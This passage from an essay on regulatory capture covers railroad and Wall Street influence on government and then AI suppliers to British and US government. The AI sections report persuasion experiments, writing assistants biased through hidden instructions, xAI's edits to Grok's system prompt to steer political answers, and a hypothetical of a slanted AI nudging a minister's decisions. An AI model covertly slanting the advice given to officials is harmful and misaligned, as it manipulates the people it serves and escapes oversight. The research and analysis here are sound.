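Rival businesses and federal officials limited the company where Herrin's control of state politics was of little use. In 1910 the Associated Jobbers of Los Angeles, a shippers' group, challenged a charge of $2.50 for each railroad car delivered to an industrial siding. According to SNAC's *Board of Railroad Commissioners of the State of California* (2016), the case went before the state commission and then the federal Interstate Commerce Commission, where the shippers won. The federal government had also supplied the detectives for the graft trials. A company that controlled the federal government would not have faced such a higher authority.

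The direct primary seems to have been the decisive change. In 1908 the reformers already had popular support, sympathetic newspapers and the graft trials, but appointed delegates could still outvote elected ones. Two years later, with many of the same leaders and much the same message, they won the nomination for governor in a direct vote. The primary may not explain the whole difference, because the league had two more years to organize and Ruef was convicted in between. The legislature also would probably not have passed the direct primary if reformers hadn't first won seats under the old rules.

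The company may also have resisted less than it once would have. Deverell notes that by 1910 even railroad executives could support the regulation of rates, which is consistent with Stigler's argument that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them.

Most of the reforms survived. The Railroad Commission became the California Public Utilities Commission in 1946 and still regulates the state's private utilities. Californians used the recall to remove a governor in 2003. But a company with enough money can also use the initiative to write a law and take it straight to the voters. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. It passed with almost 59 percent of the vote.

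## Wall Street and Washington before and after the 2008 crisis

The Southern Pacific paid for much of its influence with rail passes, retainers and monthly checks to editors. A century later, American banks had less need to buy favors, according to the economist Simon Johnson, because officials already believed that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country. Johnson had been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. In the spring of 2009, while the government was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to keep banks from failing, he argued in *The Quiet Coup*, an article in The Atlantic, that the finance industry had captured the government.

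Johnson used "coup" in the title to mean that the financial industry had gained a veto over public policy without a change of government. He argued that the industry was using this veto to block the reforms the crisis made necessary.

### A diagnosis from the IMF

Johnson had seen the same sequence of events in many of the IMF's client countries. In good years, powerful businessmen borrow too much because they expect, usually correctly, that their political friends will shift any large losses onto the state. When foreign lenders stop lending, the government has to let some of these businessmen fail, but it usually starts by helping them and making ordinary people pay. The economics of a rescue was seldom hard to work out, but the IMF's senior staff worried about whether a prime minister would be tough on his friends.

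The U.S. financial industry grew much richer before the crisis. From 1973 to 1985, the industry never earned more than 16 percent of domestic corporate profits. Its share ranged from 21 to 30 percent in the 1990s and reached 41 percent in the 2000s. Until 1982, people in finance earned about as much as other private-sector workers, but by 2007 they earned 81 percent more. Some of the industry's money went into political campaigns.

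Wall Street also supplied the government with senior officials. Robert Rubin, once co-chairman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, became Bill Clinton's Treasury secretary and later a senior figure at Citigroup. Henry Paulson ran Goldman before becoming George W. Bush's Treasury secretary. Johnson recalls a meeting of top policymakers in early 2008 where the chair said, to general agreement, that working as an investment banker was the best preparation for running a central bank.

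Johnson thinks these ties and the industry's prestige mattered more than cash. He credits them with decisions that helped the banks, such as Congress's repeal of the Depression-era separation of commercial and investment banking and an international agreement that let banks measure their own riskiness.

The list shows who gained from these policies but not who caused them. Johnson's collaborator James Kwak used a milder phrase when he summarized the essay on their blog, The Baseline Scenario. *What the IMF Would Tell the United States If It Could* (2009) described "a confluence of interests between Wall Street and Washington." A confluence could arise without anyone controlling anyone else, so it helps to look closely at a single decision.

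### How Washington stopped Brooksley Born's inquiry

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw derivatives that traded on exchanges. By the 1990s banks were also trading huge amounts of derivatives privately, or "over the counter," with each other and with large customers. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, wanted to ask whether this private market needed more rules.

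Other senior officials in the Clinton administration disagreed, and the two sides clashed at a meeting in April 1998. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* reconstructs the meeting from released White House documents. On May 7 Born's agency, the CFTC, issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) anyway. It was a concept release, which an agency uses to ask the public questions before deciding whether to propose anything, and it changed no rules.

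The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected the same day. In *Joint Statement*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction over the market. They then asked Congress for a law to restrain the agency. In July, Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, warned a House committee that a bill before it would keep her agency from acting even in a market emergency. Six days later, she told the Senate she had similar objections to the Treasury's own draft.

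Her opponents had a serious legal argument. The law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange, so a court might refuse to enforce a private contract that turned out to be a future. Just asking whether swaps, the most common private derivatives, were futures could cast doubt on an enormous number of existing deals. A witness for the SEC told Congress that ordinary swaps were not futures and that the industry overwhelmingly agreed. Rubin's deputy, Summers, said in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* that the release worried everyone with an interest in the market. Those same people would have had to follow any new rules.

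That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Congress responded by requesting a study from the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC. At a Senate hearing in 2000, the chairman of the agriculture committee recalled that he and his House counterpart had requested the study partly because of the market turmoil and partly because the CFTC might regulate on its own. Three of the group's four members had opposed Born's inquiry. Born left office in 1999, and the group's findings were unanimous. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives between large institutions from CFTC oversight.

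This non-decision is unusually well documented. Crenson had to infer what the city of Gary would have done without U.S. Steel, whereas Born put her questions in writing and her opponents signed their reply. The public record shows that the officials who stopped her agreed with the banks, but it doesn't show whether they would have thought differently if the banks had been less powerful.

It is also unclear what Born's questions would have led to. The derivatives that did the most damage in 2008 were credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. The insurer AIG had sold swaps covering more than $400 billion of securities, and by early 2009 the government had committed about $180 billion to rescuing it. A rule forcing AIG to set money aside might have prevented this. But in 1998 credit default swaps were a small part of the derivatives market, and the CFTC had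 not proposed such a rule.

### Lobbying lenders made riskier loans

Mortgage lenders' lobbying and lending are better documented. American companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying and on which issues. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) matched these reports to federal records that cover about 90 percent of mortgage lending. They compared lenders that lobbied on mortgage and securities rules with lenders that didn't, within the same metropolitan area and year.

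The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's income. Lenders that lobbied lent an extra 0.15 times income, or $7,500 more to somebody earning $50,000. They also expanded faster, and the share of their loans that they sold to investors grew faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown the most relative to their competitors.

Fewer than 1 percent of lenders in the data received money from the government's main bailout fund, but lenders that had lobbied were about 7 percentage points more likely to receive it, after controlling for size. Sixteen of the twenty lenders that had spent the most on lobbying got money.

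Lobbying may not have caused any of this, since lenders that already made risky loans had the most to lose from stricter rules and so the most reason to lobby. Igan and colleagues say they can't rule this out. To test whether politically active lenders were riskier in general, they looked at lenders that lobbied on unrelated matters, such as money laundering, and found that these did not make larger loans relative to borrowers' income. When states passed laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied more cut back more than others, which suggests they had been lending more recklessly.

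These checks make it likely that lenders lobbied to protect a risky business, though they don't measure how often the lobbying worked. Between 1999 and 2006, 93 percent of bills to tighten lending rules failed to become law, but most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them.

### A Treasury secretary's appointment diary

Johnson and Kwak later joined three other economists to look for evidence of influence in share prices, in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013). On the afternoon of Friday, November 21, 2008, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. The New York Fed is the part of the central bank that deals most closely with Wall Street. The economists tested whether firms whose executives Geithner knew gained more from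 the news than similar firms did.

The researchers started with 603 financial firms and measured each one's connections to Geithner by counting its meetings with him in his official schedule, counting shared board memberships, and noting whether it was based in New York. Citigroup had the most meetings, with 34. Because the government rescued Citigroup that same weekend, they left out the firms whose shares usually moved most closely with Citigroup's. They compared each remaining connected firm with a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose shares had behaved the same way over about a year.

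Connected firms gained about 6 percent relative to comparison firms by the end of the first full day of trading, and about 12 percent by the end of ten days. In January, when unpaid taxes threatened Geithner's confirmation, they tended to lose value, though this result was less precise.

Gains this large are unusual for the United States. Earlier research on companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney had found no effect, and Goldman's shares fell slightly more than the market when Bush chose Paulson in 2006. Acemoglu and colleagues think the crisis explains the difference. Officials had to act quickly with little oversight, so investors could expect them to rely on people they already knew. Bribery seemed an implausible explanation because even Geithner's critics regarded him as honest.

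The evidence rests on few firms. Only twelve with meetings in Geithner's schedule remained in the main comparison, and dropping one of them, the investment firm Blackstone, weakened some of the simpler estimates. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected him to do. When the government rescued Citigroup yet again in February 2009, after Geithner took office, its shares fell, presumably because investors had hoped for better terms.

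### When regulators go to work for industry

The revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and its regulators, may lead to capture because an official who hopes for a job at a bank or its law firm has a reason to go easy on them. But she might also impress a future employer by being good at her work, which would make her a tougher regulator.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on 336 SEC lawyers who handled 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Almost a third of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been the most aggressive while in government. Comparing a typical destination firm with one at the 75th percentile for such work, the more specialized firm's future recruits had won 28 percent more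 in damages and were more likely to have charged the chief executive personally.

This reassuring result had exceptions among lawyers who later joined the specialized firms. Some kinds of enforcement were weaker if the lawyers worked in Washington or if their new firm already employed many SEC alumni. The data also begin only once the SEC has filed charges, so they would miss any case an official quietly dropped before then. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group POGO, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

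In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster report that a financial firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent when it announced the hiring of a former regulator as an executive. The firms then became safer. They borrowed less, and the firm-specific swings in their share prices shrank by about 7.5 percent of the average. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines, favors that investors might have been expecting, but they could see only the actions that regulators made public. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who go through the revolving door enforce rules more strictly than their colleagues.

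These studies are evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which regulators trade leniency for jobs. They are weaker evidence against Johnson's account, which was mainly concerned with financiers who came to Washington and made policy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door covers more than one practice. A prosecutor can show a future employer the cases she has won, but a Treasury secretary who decides not to regulate a market has no such record, and if he is wrong, it may take ten years for anyone to find out.

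### Captured or just mistaken?

Johnson put the most emphasis on what is now usually called cultural capture, a concept Kwak developed. Officials come to see the world as an industry does, without anyone paying them to. In Kwak's account, people are more easily persuaded by those they identify with, look up to or know socially. In the 2000s, a successful banker could easily have influenced a financial regulator in all three ways, and she might still have sincerely believed that she had weighed the arguments on their merits.

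The share-price evidence does not support cultural capture. An official who had absorbed Wall Street's outlook would presumably want to help all big banks, but investors expected Geithner to help the ones he knew. Acemoglu and colleagues consider cultural capture plausible but say it can't explain their result.

Capture is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. In 2006 Ben Bernanke, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that banks had made "substantial strides" in measuring and managing their risks. Bernanke had spent most of his career as an academic, and many economists and, apparently, some bankers agreed with him. Stanley O'Neal pushed his investment bank, Merrill Lynch, into mortgage securities near the top of the market and later admitted his mistake. If the bankers believed their own models, officials who trusted them may simply have made the same mistake.

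A belief that suits an industry doesn't have to come from that industry. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, had been publishing defenses of unregulated markets since the 1960s, so Wall Street hardly needed to convert him. It might instead have influenced who got the job, much as Leland Stanford preferred a judge who honestly believed in protecting corporations.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare officials with similar training who had spent different amounts of time among bankers, and see who changed their minds as the evidence changed. Nobody seems to have done this for the years before 2008. Lenders' own financial decisions offer a partial substitute. Igan and colleagues reason that a lender who was truly optimistic about its mortgages would have wanted to keep them. The lenders that lobbied sold theirs at an increasing rate, and their loans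 grew even larger relative to borrowers' income from 2005 to 2007, as the housing market showed early signs of trouble. Some of these lenders may have been less confident in the mortgages than the officials who trusted them.

### Bargaining with a bank that might fail

Once large banks began to fail, they could get concessions even from officials who distrusted them, because their collapse would ruin others too. U.S. Steel's power in Gary, by contrast, came from the possibility that it would leave.

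Suppose a bank's failure would cost the public $100 billion. If the government can only rescue the bank or let it collapse, it is better off paying for any rescue that costs less than $100 billion, however badly the managers have behaved. If it can also take over the bank and run it for $30 billion, it has no reason to pay more than that for a rescue. The bank's bargaining power therefore depends on how much damage its failure would do and how good the government's alternative is.

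In September 2008 the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and lending to the financial industry quickly stopped. Citigroup and Bank of America were much larger than Lehman. According to the Atlantic essay, banks used the fear of another failure to get favorable deals. In January 2009 Bank of America received a second rescue after warning that it might not go through with its purchase of Merrill Lynch.

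The same deal also shows how much power the government still had. New York's attorney general later revealed that Paulson had threatened to replace Bank of America's chief executive if he backed out, which a captured official would be unlikely to do. Paulson had also pressed nine large banks into accepting $125 billion of public money the previous October.

The government gave the banks generous terms. It charged 5 percent on its investments, while the investor Warren Buffett had recently got 10 percent from Goldman. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg estimate that the warrants from the 25 largest deals were worth $13.8 billion and would have been worth $130.8 billion on Buffett's terms. The government's weakness is one possible explanation for the gap. Another is that the Treasury wanted healthy banks to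 take part, so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as being in trouble.

Johnson wanted the government to treat the giant banks the way the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, regularly treats failed banks. The FDIC takes them over, wipes out the shareholders, replaces the managers and sells what is left. Johnson proposed doing this with the giants and then breaking them up, but he doubted that it would happen. An IMF client eventually runs out of foreign currency and has to let some of its oligarchs fail, but the United States borrows in a currency it prints, so it could put off the decision for years.

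The government in Cotra's scenario would have a similar problem because it depends on one company's AI for its defense. It might also lack an alternative as good as the FDIC's, unless it had people who could run the company's systems without the company.

### What the banks lost in 2010, and what they got back

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, which it could not have done if finance had held a veto. The act created a bureau to protect consumers from abusive lending and, through the Volcker rule, restricted banks' trading on their own account. It brought most private derivatives under the CFTC and the SEC, largely reversing the law that had exempted them ten years earlier, after Born raised the question of regulating them. It also gave the government a procedure, which it had lacked when Lehman failed, for winding down large financial firms that were not ordinary banks.

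The industry softened the act. The final Volcker rule let banks invest up to 3 percent of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds. Johnson had written that "anything that is too big to fail is too big to exist," but the Senate rejected a cap on the size of banks by 61 votes to 33.

Banks won further concessions once public attention had moved on. Dodd-Frank had required them to move some derivatives trading out of the units that held insured deposits. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of this requirement in a spending bill it had to pass to keep the government open. The year before, reporters had found that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill that would have done the same. This is much stronger evidence of capture than anything in the Born episode, since a bank supplied most of the wording that members of Congress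 then took up. The repeal concerned one section of a very long act, however, and most of the act's derivatives rules survived.

In *The Future Of The Captured State* (2014), Johnson still wrote of "government capture by big Wall Street banks." The title of his 2009 article, "The Quiet Coup," is harder to defend, because Congress imposed rules that the industry had fought, and voters could have elected people who would impose more. The banks' later successes were on technical matters that few people followed, and look more like what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

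In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter Fed supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. This time the government took over the bank, dismissed the chief executive and let shareholders lose their money. But it protected deposits far above the legal insurance limit, because officials feared that customers would otherwise pull their money out of other banks.

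## AI systems inside the British government

British civil servants now use AI systems, many of them built on American models, to summarize papers, write emails and prepare advice for ministers. Citigroup needed members of Congress to adopt its wording before that wording could appear in a bill, whereas officials who draft with an AI system see its wording every day, whether or not the company that makes it wants anything from them.

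In *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an investigation for the New Statesman magazine, the journalist Will Dunn describes this as a quiet handover of control. He interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and members of Parliament, most of whom would not let him use their names. Four different things could lie behind his description, and each needs its own evidence:

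- **Use:** officials work with a company's AI system.
- **Dependence:** officials could not switch suppliers, or stop using AI, at a price they would accept.
- **Unintended slant:** the system favors some conclusions over others, although nobody planned it.
- **Deliberate steering:** the supplier adjusts the system so that officials reach the conclusions it wants.

Use is easy to document in Britain. No public evidence shows that slanted AI advice, deliberate or not, has changed a British minister's decision.

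### What officials use AI for

In April 2025 a group of officials who were bringing AI into government passed around a news story about the United Arab Emirates, which planned to be the first country to write laws with AI. One of them told Dunn they were tempted to reply that Britain had got there first, because an act of Parliament already contained text composed by a language model. They decided not to announce it. Dunn doesn't name the act, so readers can't check whether the text was a routine definition or something that mattered. The claim is plausible, since Brazil had passed a law written entirely by AI in 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*

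Dunn also reports that AI helped analyze departments' funding bids in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set day-to-day budgets until 2028–29. Official papers neither confirm nor rule this out. The productivity chapter of HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) describes line-by-line scrutiny of departments' accounts and the work of a new Office for Value for Money, but doesn't mention AI reading the bids. That September, HM Treasury (2025) told Parliament that its staff had two secure language models for tasks such as drafting and summarizing, and a tool that retrieves information from a set of documents. Staff could have used any of these to analyze the bids. The Treasury added that it had told staff not to let the tools replace colleagues in making decisions.

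Ministers used a different tool during the review. *Treasury has turned to AI in its bid to balance the books* (Grice, 2025) describes a kind of budget game in which they raised or cut departments' spending on a screen. If they broke the chancellor's fiscal rules, the screen flashed red and showed how much income tax would have to rise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the Spending Review* proposes AI that would go further and advise on how strong a bid is. Software that ranked bids would have far more influence than software that shortened them, and it is unclear from Dunn's account which kind the Treasury used.

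There is better evidence that civil servants use AI for summaries. An analyst told Verdict that they use tools called Redbox and Consult to condense policy recommendations and the public's responses to consultations. Both tools are part of a government set named Humphrey, after the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Humphrey ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* (Jackson, 2025).

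### What ministers hoped for

In November 2024, a few months after Keir Starmer's ministers took office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the cabinet that AI could bring growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work. Simon Case, then the country's most senior civil servant, told Dunn that the ministers had just discovered how hard their jobs were and saw AI as "the way out of this problem."

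The Tony Blair Institute, whose main funder is the foundation of the American software billionaire Larry Ellison, estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot." HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, describes the £45 billion as a long-term estimate for the whole digital transformation of the public sector, of which AI is only a part. Three weeks later, HM Treasury told Parliament that it had made no central assessment of what AI would cost or save in each public service.

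Departments have firmer plans to save smaller amounts. Dunton reports in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* that they expect to save £13.8 billion a year by 2028–29, with a significant share coming from digital technology, including AI. Dunn writes that the Spending Review told departments to cut spending by at least 16 percent in real terms, but that figure applies only to administration budgets. Departmental spending as a whole is rising.

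The government's argument for AI doesn't depend on the largest estimates. In 2024, public sector productivity was 4.6 percent lower than before the pandemic, and the government hopes AI will shorten hospital waiting times and speed up planning decisions. Case defended even AI-drafted laws, asking why anyone would resist a technology that could save so much time. The linguist Emily Bender answers that writing is a form of thinking, and that a court case decades later might depend on one word in a law. Her point is a good one about laws, but it applies less to the many routine letters that officials write.

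Advice to ministers wasn't neutral before AI either. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that in the 1990s ministers were "prisoners of their officials," who had a monopoly on advice. A minister who can use AI to question the evidence directly may be less dependent, unless one company's system replaces the officials as her only source of advice.

Some former politicians now work for the suppliers. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister set up the government's AI Security Institute, advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. The official committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time told Sunak not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office. Dunn also found 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. These ties give the companies access and perhaps a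 friendly hearing, but they aren't evidence that anyone has tampered with an AI system's advice.

### Could the government switch or stop?

The government has signed agreements with three suppliers: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) and similar memorandums with OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). All three are voluntary and not legally binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum lasts 36 months. It says that the company and Google Cloud are to explore offering departments a "Gemini for Government," named after Google's model, but it gives the company no advantage in competing for contracts.

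On paper, the government can leave these loose agreements. Engadget wrote in *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* that if Anthropic offers a deal, Britain can take it. Engadget also suggested that one reason for suppliers to sign them is that regulators who come to depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favor it.

Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, that will at first help people find work. Its engineers are working alongside civil servants, and Anthropic says the goal is for the government to maintain the system independently. But the assistant runs on Anthropic's model, Claude, so even if officials could run the service without Anthropic's staff, they would need another model if Anthropic withdrew Claude.

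Giving up AI altogether may become harder than changing suppliers. Departments have to cut their administration budgets by 2029–30, and the government has set aside money to help staff leave. If the people who used to read thousands of consultation responses go, a department that turned off its summarizing tool would have to hire and train replacements. A department could become this dependent without signing a long contract, and having several competing suppliers would not help much if they all raised their prices or refused the same kind of work.

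Britain's choice is also mostly between foreign companies. Dunn compares this to Britain's nuclear deterrent, which uses missiles leased from the United States, while France built its own deterrent and has its own AI developer, Mistral. The French government has also produced a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. A British department could do something similar with a model that anyone may download, though such a model might be less capable.

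### Talking people into things

Britain has also supplied most of the participants for research on how well AI persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

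The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. At least a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Presenting many facts worked better, but the facts became less reliable, and nearly 30 percent of the checkable claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

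A minister usually reads a summary and doesn't debate with it. In one study, conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. The models in the study had also been told to persuade, while a briefing tool is presumably told to be balanced.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they thought were the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, but a department that kept using GPT-4o over that period would have seen the same product name on both versions.

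A follow-up study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), measured what people did as well as what they thought. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament, or about something neutral. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversations increased the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the conversation that shifted attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

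If ministers respond in the same way, an AI system might have more effect by prompting a sympathetic minister to act than by converting a hostile one. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, while a minister who makes a controversial decision has to defend it against colleagues, newspapers and the opposition, who will argue the other side. The researchers also paid people to take part in both sets of experiments, and doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations in everyday life. Officials are an exception, because they use these systems as part of their jobs.

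### Writing with a biased assistant

Officials spend much of their time writing, so experiments on writing assistants may be a closer match to their work. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused.

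The researchers biased the assistant by adding a hidden instruction to the participant's text to give reasons why social media was good, or bad. At first this didn't work well, because the model followed the opinions of people who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. The assistant then influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

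Some of the same researchers have since confirmed the result with 2,582 more people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, participants wrote about standardized testing in schools while an AI assistant suggested text that favored it. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). Even the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion shifted their views. People who read the same arguments as a list shifted less.

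The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

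The warnings failed, which is a problem for a government that relies on telling staff to be careful. However, the researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong bias and measured only the short-term effect. An official who has worked on school testing for ten years may also be harder to influence than someone writing about it for the first time, but nobody has tested that with these tools.

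### Do officials follow the machine?

People don't always do what an AI system recommends. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether each set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33 percent of the time when the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Although participants kept their own answer in most disagreements, the bias still had plenty of opportunities to spread.

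Research on real officials is also reassuring about how they treat advice from algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither ordinary citizens nor the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment deferred more to the algorithm. Citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants were not. The researchers suspect that the officials were unusually alert because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits.

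The Dutch advice was a visible recommendation that an official could accept or reject. An official reading a summary has less to reject, because she can't easily see what it left out. The overloaded superior described by Aghion and Tirole at least knows that she is reading someone's proposal.

### When the supplier changes the answers

AI systems can acquire a slant that nobody intended. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, a reporter using ChatGPT got the answer that it hadn't happened, most likely because the model's training data ended earlier. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, heard his colleagues repeatedly use "I rise to speak," a phrase from the American Congress, during three hours of speeches in Parliament. The phrase is harmless, but it shows how a model's tendencies can show up in many politicians' speeches at once.

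Outsiders can also slant an AI system's answers. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions about the war in Ukraine. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources linked to Russian intelligence. Propagandists can influence chatbots by publishing many websites for them to learn from, so a supplier may not know what its system has learned.

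The clearest examples of deliberate changes come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok follows a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for Grok on the social network X, and it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts.

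That July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and its answer was polarization caused by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times described the exchange that September. It analyzed thousands of Grok's responses and found that xAI had made them more conservative on many issues. Steering can also go wrong, as it did earlier in July, when Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company apologized.

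xAI's changes to Grok show that a supplier can alter a model's political answers for all users overnight. People noticed because Grok was replying in public and some of the changes were crude. The bias of a system with a secret loyalty would be much subtler, and only a few officials would see its work. But a department that runs a fixed version of a model under its own instructions would not have received xAI's new prompts. The department would still depend on how the supplier had trained the model, and would have to move to a newer version once the supplier retired the old one.

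It can be hard to tell whether a company is steering its users or being cautious. Dunn found that Google's AI summary discussed Joe Biden's cognitive problems when he searched for "Biden dementia," but offered nothing for "Trump dementia." Google might have wanted to please the president, or it might have blocked a sensitive subject to avoid a lawsuit. The results also vary from one search to the next, so this is weak evidence. Nothing comparable has come to light about the tools British officials use.

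### One letter to a minister

Suppose a group of novelists asks a minister to make AI companies get permission before they train models on books. An official gathers thirty pages of evidence. If the minister read it all, she would be equally likely to agree or refuse. An AI system turns the evidence into a one-page summary, then a list of options, then a reply for her to sign. The system is slightly biased toward AI companies, either by accident or because its supplier wants it to be.

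The summary includes an estimate of the investment Britain might lose but not the income the novelists say they have lost. The options are based on the summary, so they describe a permission rule as risky and a voluntary code as practical. The draft reply thanks the novelists and says the government has no current plans to legislate. The minister could change any of this, but she has little time to review it because she has forty other letters to sign.

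If each slanted step multiplied the odds of a refusal by 1.25, one step would raise the chance from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Three would multiply the odds by 1.25³, or about 1.95, and raise the chance to 66 percent. In a hundred evenly balanced cases, AI companies would win about sixteen more than they should. The 1.25 is invented, and the calculation assumes that every step leans the same way and nobody corrects it. If the official rewrote the summary herself, the chance would fall to 61 percent.

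She is most likely to notice the slant because she has seen the evidence, but checking every summary against thirty pages would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The minister sees that the reply fits the options and that the options fit the summary. The novelists receive a polite refusal much like those ministers sent long before AI. None of these people could point to a mistake, because refusing was a reasonable decision. Somebody could detect the slant only by comparing many cases or giving the same evidence to another company's model. The Treasury could already run the second check if its two language models come from different companies.

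## AI companies and United States federal policy, 2025 to 2026

In Britain, a supplier's influence on a minister would be hidden in summaries and drafts. Several leaders of American AI companies can influence their government more directly, because they can talk to the president on the phone. In 2026 the Trump administration spent months deciding whether the government should test the most powerful AI models before their release. Reporters established what the people involved wanted, but not always who persuaded whom.

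The administration had started by removing AI rules. Trump repealed many of Joe Biden's AI safeguards within hours of returning to office in January 2025, and that December he signed an order against state AI laws. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). While the December order was still a draft, the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect wrote that AI firms had "already captured the White House."

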